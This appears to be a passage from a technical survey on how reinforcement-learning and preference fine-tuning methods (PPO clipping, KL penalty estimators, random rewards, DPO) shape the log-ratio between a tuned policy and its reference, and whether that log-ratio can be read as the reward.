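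Huang and colleagues also ran a milder version with the rewards from the running example, where the best response earns 1, the second-best 0.8, and each of 100 worthless responses 0. The best response started with probability 1/16. With a fixed reference and steps of size 1, training first reached an average reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. Resets permit a much stronger penalty (β of about 1.28 instead of 0.042), which keeps each round closer to an exponential tilt. They should therefore also improve the order of the log-ratios, though perhaps not their scale.

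### How a network spreads an update

A table with an independent entry for each response is a very poor model of training on whole responses. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, and training will never sample it again. Nearly all computed log-ratios are for responses like this, and they change because the model generalises from the responses that training did sample.

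For a small step, a linear approximation shows how this works. Write θ for the network's weights. A gradient step changes θ by η times the average of advantage × ∇ log π(y′|x′), where x′ is a training prompt, y′ is a response that the policy wrote to it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The log-probability of any other response y to a prompt x changes by approximately ∇ log π(y|x) multiplied by that change in θ. Therefore

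change in log π(y|x) ≈ η × average over (x′, y′) of [ advantage(x′, y′) × K(y, y′) ],

K(y, y′) = ∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′).

The function K is a similarity kernel, known in the theory of neural networks as the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when raising the probability of y′ would also raise that of y, zero when the two don't interact, and negative when they compete. Over a whole run, the log-ratio of y is the sum of these changes. It is a smoothed record of the advantages of everything that training sampled, with more weight on the responses that the network treats as similar to y. (The table of logits is the special case in which responses interact only through the softmax.)

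Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, too rare for training to sample. Let K be 0.5 between D and B, and zero between D and the others. The first step then raises D's log-probability by 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.081 per unit of step size, while the log-probability of A, the best response, still falls. This calculation doesn't use D's own reward, so D might be as good as B, or it might be B's argument with a wrong last line. The log-ratio gives the right reward for D only if responses that are similar under the network's K also have similar rewards.

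How well it matches is an empirical question, which *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) partly answers. Its token-by-token analysis adapts one that Ren and Sutherland developed for supervised fine-tuning. A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Tomihari splits the kernel into two corresponding components. The representation component is the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors, and the gradient component covers the effect of changing the layers that produce those vectors.

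Tomihari found that feature vectors from different texts point in broadly similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so every pair in both samples had a positive inner product. When the inner product is positive, rewarding a token sampled in one context makes the representation component raise that token's logit more than any other token's in the other context, whatever the text is about. This happens because the update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the rest, and the final layer applies the same pattern wherever the features overlap.

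A token's log-ratio therefore contains a term that has little to do with the prompt at hand. It reflects how often the token appeared in better-than-average responses during training, compared with worse-than-average ones. How large this term is remains unclear. The gradient component can reinforce it or cancel it, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on that component. The study's aim was to explain why outputs lose diversity during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't compare log-ratios with rewards. (Its explanation is that positive rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to say. Exact gradients can't do that through the general level of the reward, because adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. The sharpening has to come from differences in reward or from sampling noise.)

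### Rewards that the network cannot represent

Some of these errors would remain even if training continued until the gradient vanished. A log-linear policy shows why. Its log-ratio is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, plus a constant for each prompt, and training adjusts only the weights. This is a common simplification of fine-tuning, in which the pretrained network supplies the features.

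For such a policy, the gradient of the penalised objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

(features − average features) × (reward − β × log-ratio).

At the end of training this is zero, so the difference between the reward and the reading is uncorrelated with every feature. The reading is therefore a least-squares fit of the reward by the features, with each response weighted by its probability under the final policy. The part of the reward that the features can't express doesn't appear in the log-ratio. Responses that the final policy rarely produces have almost no influence on the fit, so their readings can be badly wrong with little effect on the objective.

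Suppose A and C have identical features in the running example, perhaps because C is a copy of A with a flaw that the features don't capture. The policy must then give both the same log-ratio. A and C keep their original proportions of 0.05 to 0.35, so together they act like one response with an average reward of 0.125. Training to the end gives B a reading 0.675 higher than A's, although A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's. The final policy, which further training would not improve, chooses B more than 99.9% of the time and earns about 0.80, against 0.876 at the true optimum.

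Huang and colleagues exclude this case from their convergence guarantees for log-linear policies by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. A real network is less rigid than a log-linear policy because it can also change its features during training. But it still has to fit rewards over an enormous number of responses with far fewer weights, so some misfit will remain.

Bellman errors, the mismatches between a policy's successive forecasts of reward, break the same misfit down by token. A reading is the reward plus the sum of these errors, up to the usual constant, and Xie and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly minimising them. An error's position in the text determines which comparisons it distorts. In the version of the example where B and C share a first token, if the network undervalues that token by 0.1 but is otherwise consistent, the readings of B and C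 both drop by 0.1 relative to A's. The gap between A and B becomes 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the gap between B and C stays correct because the error came before they diverged. Readings are therefore most reliable for comparing responses that differ only near the end.

Small errors also add up. If the errors on 500 tokens are independent and each has a typical size of 0.01, their total has a typical size of 0.22, which is larger than the reward gap between A and B. If every error were +0.01, the total would be 5, and a response 100 tokens longer than another would gain one unit from its length alone. A network that reuses the same weights at every token is likely to make systematic errors, which are more dangerous than random ones.

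### One strategy, many prompts

Similarity also crosses from one prompt to another. A model that earns rewards for solving equations by substitution will try substitution on other problems, including some where it's a poor choice. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, isolates this effect in a small mathematical model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that a checker supplies. The preprint has a single author and is separate from the mirror-descent analysis by Liu, Li and Wei.)

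In the model, a policy is a set of probabilities over strategies, and these probabilities are the same for every prompt. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each prompt. Liu shows that natural-gradient updates multiply the probability of strategy j by exp(τ f_j) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, where f_j is the strategy's average success over all the training prompts and τ measures the amount of training. This is an exponential tilt, as before, but it depends on the strategy's average success rather than its success on the prompt in question.

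For example, let 80% of the training prompts be ordinary and 20% unusual, with two strategies that start out equally likely.

| | Solves ordinary prompts | Solves unusual prompts | Average success | Probability at τ = 10 | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Enumeration | 50% | 90% | 58% | 0.17 | −1.09 |

Training raises the overall success rate from 66% to 71% but cuts it from 50% to 23% on unusual prompts. Someone reading the log-ratios on those prompts would conclude that the reward strongly favoured substitution, when it favoured enumeration nine to one. The log-ratio also doesn't separate right from wrong answers within a strategy, because training in this model changes only the choice of strategy. Every update was ideal in the previous section's sense, so sharing weights is the only cause of the error.

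Liu also proves the converse. If each prompt had its own independent policy, exact updates would never lower any prompt's success rate. When prompts share strategies, and each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the prompts, every update that raises average success lowers the success rate on at least one prompt.

If training lowers the total probability of the correct responses to a prompt, at least one of them has a negative log-ratio. The incorrect responses gain the probability that the correct ones lose, so at least one of those has a positive log-ratio. Reading the log-ratio as a reward therefore ranks some incorrect response above some correct one. This argument uses only the success rates before and after training, so it doesn't depend on the strategy model.

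There is some evidence that training lowers the success rate on some prompts. A model's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If training lowered no problem's success rate, the tuned model's pass@k could not fall below the original's for any k. Liu examines scores that Zhou published for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and tested on Omni-MATH. The tuned model leads by 0.149 at k = 1 and by 0.030 at k = 64, but trails by 0.008 at k = 256. On another benchmark, MATH500, it never trails for k up to 256. A deficit of 0.008 at a single point could easily be noise, and Liu calls the reading of these curves indicative. The steady shrinking of the lead is more informative, but it could happen without any problem becoming harder.

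The model applies to GRPO only loosely. In a simulation, Liu found that GRPO's policy stayed within a total variation distance of 0.0003 of the best-fitting tilt, so their probabilities for any set of strategies differed by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the accompanying argument starts from the natural-gradient flow and changes only how it scales advantages. Ordinary gradient steps would also multiply each strategy's push by its own probability, as they do on the table of logits. The argument also divides advantages by a single standard deviation for the overall success rate, whereas GRPO uses a separate one for each prompt, which would make the tilt follow an average that gives some prompts more weight than others.

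Liu's preprint describes the updates as having a KL anchor to the base model, but in the derivation the anchor's strength only sets the speed of training, and the tilt grows without limit. A true penalty toward a fixed reference would stop it at 1/β. The appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every prompt, which contradicts the main theorem's assumption that some prompts can be solved by only one strategy. A second version of the theorem allows the other strategies a small chance of solving those prompts. Liu did not train a language model, so nobody has yet shown in this framework how much of a real log-ratio comes from a strategy's average success and how much from the prompt itself.

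## What do clipping and the practical KL penalty add to the log-ratio?

The gradient steps in the previous section used fresh responses from the current policy and the exact KL penalty. PPO and its successors usually take several steps on each batch of responses, clip the updates, and estimate the penalty from samples. Clipping makes the log-ratio less sensitive to the size of the advantage. Some common versions of the penalty do not pull the policy toward the reference on average, and others pull it in a way that distorts the reward gaps. Training on random rewards can also change a model a great deal, even though there is no reward information for the log-ratio to reflect.

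### The clipped objective

Generating responses is slow, so PPO draws a batch, keeps a frozen copy of the policy that wrote it (π_old), and takes several gradient steps on that batch. For each token a after the text s, it computes the ratio w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which is 1 when the batch is new. The token then contributes

min( w × advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

to the objective, where clip replaces any w outside the range with the nearer end of it. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

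For a token with an advantage of +1, the minimum equals w while w is below 1.2, so the gradient raises the token's probability. Above 1.2, the minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. For a token with an advantage of −1, the minimum equals −w while w is above 0.8, so the gradient lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, the minimum is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero.

| Advantage | w below 0.8 | w from 0.8 to 1.2 | w above 1.2 |
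|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | pushed up | pushed up | no push |
| −1 | no push | pushed down | pushed down |

Clipping removes the gradient that would move a token's probability ratio further outside the clip range, but it doesn't bring the ratio back, so the ratio can still end up well outside the range. One large step can overshoot the range, the optimiser's momentum can carry the weights further, and updates to other tokens can change this token's ratio through the shared weights.

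Clipping also has no effect on the first step after a batch is drawn, because every w is then 1. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one step per batch with ε = 0.2. Only 1,057 of the 434,000 steps in their main experiments (0.24%) had any token outside the clipping range, probably because of small numerical differences between the two ways of computing probabilities. None of the 27,500 steps in an earlier set did. Readers therefore need the number of steps per batch, as well as ε, to judge how much clipping affected a run.

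### Rare and common tokens

With a clipping factor of 1.2, the objective stops pushing a token's probability up from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, and from 0.5 once it reaches 0.6. These gains are 0.002 and 0.1, but both raise the log-probability by log 1.2, or about 0.18, per batch. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 13 batches. A tenfold fall takes about 11, because the lower limit is slightly further away (log 0.8 is −0.22).

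However, clipping mostly interrupts the gains of rare tokens, because they reach the limit sooner. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 requires a logit increase of only 0.18, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 requires 0.41 and going from 0.8 to 0.96 requires 1.79. A token that starts above 0.83 can't reach the upper limit at all, since its probability would have to exceed 1.

Clipping weakens the link between the log-ratio and the size of the advantage. Suppose two rare tokens have advantages of 1 and 3, and the updates on each batch push both to the clipping limit. Each token's log-ratio rises by about 0.18 per batch, so both are near 1.8 after ten batches. Ideal updates would have kept the log-ratios in a ratio of one to three. When clipping is this active, a token's log-ratio mainly reflects the number of batches in which the token did better than average.

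The clipping limit applies to each token separately, so it barely restrains the probability of a whole response. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as likely within one batch.

### Does clipping keep the policy near the reference?

Several widely used methods, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, can run with clipping and no KL penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that their theory covers these methods too. They prove that if the ratio of the tuned policy to the reference stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every token in every context, the KL divergence between the two is at most about ε²/2 per token, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

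The bound is correct, but PPO doesn't satisfy its premise, because PPO measures the ratio against π_old, which it replaces with every batch, rather than against the fixed reference. A token whose probability rises to the clipping limit in every batch can be 10 times as likely as under the reference after 13 batches and 9,000 times as likely after 50. Mao and colleagues' runs drew 500 batches. Anyone with both models can test the premise by checking whether every token's log-ratio lies between −0.22 and 0.18.

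A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference and still have log-ratios that don't reflect the sizes of the reward gaps. In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Suppose a hard limit did keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The best policy would raise A to 0.06, lower C to 0.28 and give B the remaining 0.66. This policy would be the same if A's reward were 0.81 or 100, so the log-ratios would show only the order of the rewards. At the KL-regularised optimum, by contrast, the gaps between log-ratios are proportional to the gaps between rewards.

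In Huang and colleagues' analysis of simplified versions of PPO, a penalty for moving away from a regularly reset reference controls the ratios without clipping. Clipping instead limits how much samples with very large weights degrade the estimates. In a run without a penalty, clipping can slow the growth of the tilt strength, but it doesn't provide the β that such a run lacks.

### How programs implement the KL penalty

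The penalty in the theory is β times the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. A training program can estimate it in two places, one of which is the reward. The program subtracts β times each sampled log-ratio from the reward before computing the update, and treats the log-ratio as a constant. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient exactly equals the gradient of the penalised objective.

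Alternatively, the program can add the penalty to the loss and differentiate it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes GRPO's objective this way. A KL estimator used in the loss can have the right average value but the wrong average gradient. Let L be the log-ratio of a sample. When the samples come from the current policy, three common estimators behave as follows.

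| Term in the loss | Its average gradient |
|---|---|
| L | zero |
| L²/2 | the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), as intended |
| exp(−L) − 1 + L | the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the other direction |

The gradient in the first row averages to zero, even though the average of L is the KL divergence. Because π_ref is constant, the gradient of L is ∇ log π. Averaging this over π gives Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The calculation leaves out how a change in the weights changes which responses the policy writes, which is the source of the penalty's entire effect.

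Mao and colleagues used this first form with β = 0.01 in their random-reward runs. They point out that changing the reference's values would not change the update, so they don't treat β as a force toward the reference. The theory does not justify multiplying the log-ratios of such a run by 0.01.

In real runs the average isn't exactly zero either. Mao and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. For a single token, the term then moves probability from the tokens that sampling allows to those it excludes, whatever the reference model is.

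The third form is never negative and also has the right average value, but it leads to a different optimum. For each prompt, the final policy satisfies

π/π_ref = β / (μ − r),

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is not an exponential tilt. The table shows the result for the running example with β = 0.1.

| Response | Reward | Probability at this optimum | Reading | Reading under the intended penalty |
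|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.676 | 0.260 | 0.203 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.003 |
| C | 0 | 0.035 | −0.231 | −0.797 |

The order is right, but the gap between A and B has grown from 0.2 to 0.33, and the gap between B and C has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.16. More training would not correct this. To interpret a stated β, readers therefore need to know where the program applied the penalty and which estimator it used.

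### Data from a different policy

Training data don't always come from the policy that the program assumes. They may come from human writers or a mixture of models, whose probabilities nobody can compute. Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, works out what happens when a program measures ratios from the reference but draws its data from another distribution, π_data. With a KL penalty, the solution satisfies

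β × log-ratio = advantage − c × (π_ref/π_data),

where c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the data come from the reference, the last term is the same for every response and drops out of comparisons. Otherwise it varies. Liu shows that c is never negative when the advantages average zero under the reference, so responses that are rarer in the data than in the reference get lower readings than they deserve.

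The effect can be large. Suppose the data in the running example contain A half as often as the reference would write it, with shares of 0.025, 0.625 and 0.35. For β = 0.1, c is about 0.234. The readings are then 0.003 for A and 0.046 for B, which is the wrong order, and A's final probability is 0.05 instead of 0.38. More training would not remove this error, because the optimiser has already found the exact solution to its problem.

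To correct the bias, Liu learns a separate scaling factor for each prompt alongside the policy. The bias comes from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The scaling factor absorbs that requirement, so the solution is again an exponential tilt.

### Rewards that carry no information

Training on random rewards shows directly what the training process adds to the log-ratio. If a coin flip decides the reward of every response, all responses have the same expected reward, so the reference model is already the KL-regularised optimum. Every log-ratio should then be zero, and any nonzero value is an error in reading the reward.

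Mao and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is zero on average in this case, because swapping the zeros and ones in a group of coin flips reverses every advantage, and both outcomes are equally likely. But individual gradients are not zero, so the weights take a random walk. In the running example, with a table of logits and groups of four responses, 500 updates of size 0.1 would produce a log-ratio gap between A and B with a typical size of 0.6, if the probabilities stayed near their starting values. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives an apparent reward difference of 0.06, whose sign depends on the coin flips.

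Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards greatly improved Qwen-Math models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, although such noise would be expected to be useless or harmful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that several other model families did not gain as much. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping. Random pushes up and down would normally cancel, but the upper clipping limit stops increases in the probabilities of rare tokens early and leaves common tokens more room to grow. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen-Math is often good mathematics.

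Clipping doesn't seem to be necessary for gains. According to Mao and colleagues, an appendix of *Spurious Rewards* reports occasional successful runs without it, and they saw gains in the earlier runs where no token left the clip range. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but provides no meaningful learning signal, and they also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. Part of their case is an upper bound on the clipping bias. The runs in which clipping never took effect are stronger evidence than this bound, which includes a factor of one over the smallest probability that the model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that factor is at least 100,000.

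Other researchers question what the gains mean. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems during its original training. In their experiments on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the gains to layers that retrieve memorised answers. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artefacts, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

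Memorisation can't be the full explanation, because Mao and colleagues obtained large gains on generated problems. They started eight random-reward runs from each of 37 released training snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, and trained each run for 500 updates on arithmetic word problems. None of the 200 runs that started from main pre-training snapshots ended at 50% accuracy or above. Of the 96 that started from snapshots of the later mid-training stage, which included similar arithmetic material, 15 did.

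Runs from the same snapshot ended at very different scores. The first mid-training snapshot started at 13.5%, and its eight runs, which differed only in their random seeds, ended at 77.5%, 77.0%, 67.5%, 59.0%, 17.5%, 16.0%, 5.0% and 2.5%. Some of the change is also in how the model presents its answers. When the scorer required the answer line that the prompt asked for, all 15 of the runs that had ended at 50% or above fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero.

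Two further experiments show that the results depend heavily on the model and the prompts. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring snapshots of a model on the same fixed set of responses, with random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier snapshot, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When they came from the later snapshot, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Both snapshots had identical data and rewards in each comparison, so the difference in their gains must come from the networks.

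In the second experiment, random tokens replaced the training questions. When the mathematics instruction stayed in the prompt, accuracy on real questions started at 20.5% and ended anywhere from near zero to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test. The weights still moved about as far without the instruction, by one rough measure (the average size of one of the trained matrices was 2.30, against 2.10 with the instruction). So stable accuracy doesn't imply that the log-ratios stayed near zero.

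### What a log-ratio would report after random rewards

The accuracy figures already have implications for token-level readings, because Mao and colleagues tested each model by always taking its most likely next token. If training changes the answer to a question, there is a first token where the old and new outputs differ. At that token, the new choice was no more likely than the old one before training and is at least as likely afterwards, so its log-ratio must be at least as high as the old choice's.

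In the run that went from 13.5% to 77.5%, at least 128 of the 200 test questions changed from wrong to right. On each, the log-ratio at that token favours the path to the right answer, or at worst ties. In the run that fell to 2.5%, at least 22 questions changed from right to wrong. Someone comparing the two models would infer that the first run rewarded correct answers and the second rewarded wrong ones, though the rewards in both runs were coin flips.

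This matters for any test that judges log-ratios by whether they pick out correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that changing the answer checker does not change the distribution of random-reward runs, because nothing in training depends on the checker. If the log-ratios from such a run still separate right answers from wrong ones, the cause is the model, the prompts and chance. Predicting success, as log-ratios do in Oh and colleagues' agent benchmarks, is therefore not enough to show that a log-ratio reflects the training reward.

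Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the log-ratio itself in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on random rewards between 0 and 1, using either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones, and tracked log-likelihood and entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens). The log-ratio for a fixed text is the change in its log-likelihood since the start of training.

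With the varied prompts, OLMo 3's log-likelihood fell by similar amounts on mathematics, code and instruction following, and its entropy rose. The performance of the version that had already learned from example answers collapsed at around step 400. With the 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly and the damage stayed mostly within mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by only about three points. Qwen2.5-Math improved with the 100 mathematics prompts, but with the varied ones it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

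Clay and colleagues explain the broad collapse by saying that random rewards encourage every behaviour equally, which eventually flattens the policy. But the average gradient is zero, so the flattening has to come from noise, clipping or the optimiser. (AdamW, the optimiser in Mao and colleagues' runs, rescales gradients using their recent history, so a gradient that averages zero need not produce steps that average zero.)

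An average log-likelihood also can't show the size of the reading error, because only the differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Nobody appears to have published those differences for a random-reward run. To measure them, one could simply train two copies of a model with the same prompts and settings, one on the real reward and one on coin flips, and compute both sets of log-ratios on the same responses. This would take several random-reward runs, because they vary so much.

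Random rewards would still be an imperfect comparison. With groups of four, coin flips give differing rewards, and therefore a push, in seven groups out of eight, even on prompts that the model always answers correctly. A real checker gives identical rewards on those prompts and produces no push, so random rewards may exaggerate the noise in an ordinary run. They would also fail to reproduce errors that arise only with a real reward, such as the early loss of rare but excellent responses.

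## What does learning from a limited set of preferences do to the log-ratio?

In the previous sections, the log-ratio was a by-product of raising a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the log-ratio itself. Each training example contains a prompt, a response that a labeller preferred and a response that the labeller rejected. The loss on the example is

−log σ( reading of the preferred response − reading of the rejected response ),

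where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. Developers train explicit reward models with the same loss, using the network's score in place of β times the log-ratio. DPO doesn't sample from the policy or clip its updates, so the errors that come from those steps can't arise. Its own errors come mostly from the data, because a finite set of pairs constrains the readings of very few responses.

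A DPO-trained log-ratio may rank new pairs of responses as the labellers would without equalling the reward behind their choices. The ranking is correct whenever the difference between two responses' log-ratios has the same sign as the difference between their rewards, even if the sizes differ. Most published tests measure ranking.

### What the loss leaves open

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means labellers choose A 55% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the readings of A and B differ by 0.2. For β = 0.1, A's probability must then be 0.616 times B's. The loss does not constrain C's probability, so all three policies below have the same minimal loss.

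| Policy | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Readings (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.050, 0.600, 0.350 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DPO solution 1 (the optimum) | 0.381, 0.619, 0.0001 | 0.203, 0.003, −0.797 |
| DPO solution 2 | 0.248, 0.402, 0.350 | 0.160, −0.040, 0 |
| DPO solution 3 | 0.038, 0.062, 0.900 | −0.027, −0.227, 0.094 |

In solution 3, both responses in the training data have lost probability, and the worthless C has the highest reading. Reinforcement learning would correct this because the policy would keep sampling C and getting no reward. DPO never samples C, and its loss has no term that penalises moving probability to C. β sets the scale of the readings but doesn't add such a penalty. The solution that training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises.

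Even the gap between A and B is reliable only with a lot of data. If the dataset has only one comparison and A won it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.598 at the true gap of 0.2 to 0.049 at a gap of 3, and it has no minimum. The final gap then depends on how long training ran. Estimating the gap with a typical error of 0.1 would take about 400 comparisons of the same two responses, so if each pair appears only once, the estimate depends on the network pooling evidence across pairs. Explicit reward models have this problem too, since they use the same loss.

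### Preferred responses that lose probability

In solution 3, the probabilities of both trained responses fall, which is common in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, meaning that the loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred responses drops. The researchers produced it even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the largest fall from each of ten such runs.

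| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

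If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens fall by the same amount, the comparison between them is unaffected, but the comparison with tokens that gained probability is distorted. In the OLMo runs, "No" fell and "Yes" rose, so the log-ratio ranks "Yes" above "No" after training on data that favoured "No". A shift from "Yes" to "yes", which a user would hardly notice, also creates a large gap in the log-ratio between two answers that a labeller would score equally.

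Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the network's output layer, where a token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector with the feature vector for the text so far. DPO moves the feature vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As an invented example, suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for Yes, (−1, 0) for No and (−1.2, 1) for Never. Training on a preference for No over Never then moves the feature vector in the direction (0.2, −1). A step of (0.2, −1) lowers the logit of Never by 1.24 and the logit of No by 0.2, and raises the logit of Yes by 0.2.

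If the probabilities start at 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Yes and 0.05 for Never, ten units of movement lower No to 0.13, raise Yes to 0.87 and reduce Never almost to zero. The log-ratio of No is then 10.4 higher than that of Never, which matches the preference in the training data, but 4 lower than that of Yes. Yes rises because the update subtracts the vector for Never from the vector for No, which cancels what they share, and the remainder happens to point slightly towards Yes.

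For longer responses, the same researchers measure similarity by adding up the feature vectors along each response. They score each pair by the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs from the data prevented the drop and worked better than adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred responses.

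Similar pairs are hard to avoid because preference datasets are usually built from several models' answers to the same prompt. *DPO-Shift* (2025) makes this point about UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind. It also finds that preferred responses lose probability on test prompts as well as training prompts.

### Does unlimited data solve the problem?

DPO recovers the reward, up to the usual constant, if there are enough comparisons of every pair of responses and the policy can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that with a less flexible policy, such as a real network, DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset.

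Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which start out equally likely. The policy has one adjustable number, θ. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely by the same factor, so the readings must take the form α, −α and 0, up to a constant. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that gap and sets α close to 1. The second response, which has the highest reward, then has the lowest reading, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The labels contain only the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and more labels like these would not help.

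Training the same policy on the rewards themselves instead makes the readings a least-squares fit weighted by the policy's own probabilities, as the section on shared weights showed for log-linear policies. With a strong penalty, this sets α to −0.5, so the readings are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best response now ranks first, but the other two are still in the wrong order. Both methods compress three rewards into one number, but DPO's result depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

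Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They claim that DPO and reward-based training pursue equivalent objectives if and only if, for every training pair,

log π_ref(preferred) − log π_ref(rejected) > −(reward gap)/β.

This condition holds exactly when the KL-regularised optimum gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. The running example violates it. For A and B, the left side is −2.48 and the right side is −2, and the optimum gives B more probability than A. Yet the correct gap of 0.2 between the readings still minimises the DPO loss, and when the comparisons also cover C, the minimum is exactly π*. The "only if" is too strong because the algebra that turns rewards into readings works for any reference policy that gives every response some probability.

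Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still making the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. As they acknowledge, the reward-based optimum can also rank the two responses this way. Their point is about the policy's raw probabilities, not the rewards read from the log-ratio.

They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this state, because its gradient contains the factor σ(−gap), which shrinks as the gap between the readings grows. For A and B, the factor only falls from 0.5 to 0.44 by the time the two are equally likely, which hardly slows training. The slowdown could be serious for long responses. If the reference log-probabilities differ by 50 and β is 0.1, the factor falls to 0.007 by the time the preferred response is as likely as the other.

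### Implicit and explicit reward models on the same data

Researchers can train an explicit reward model on the same pairs and compare its accuracy with that of the log-ratio, where accuracy is the share of new pairs ranked as the labellers ranked them. The measurements are more mixed than the summary of the literature in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which rates generalisation to unfamiliar data as strong for RLHF and weak for DPO.

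Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback), then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two kinds of model performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the time, though the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

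Lin and colleagues then ran tests with Gemma-2B, changing one thing at a time. The implicit reward did worse when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and also when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses. They also used each kind of reward to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The win rate against GPT-4 on a benchmark of instructions rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with labels from the explicit model, and to 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward.

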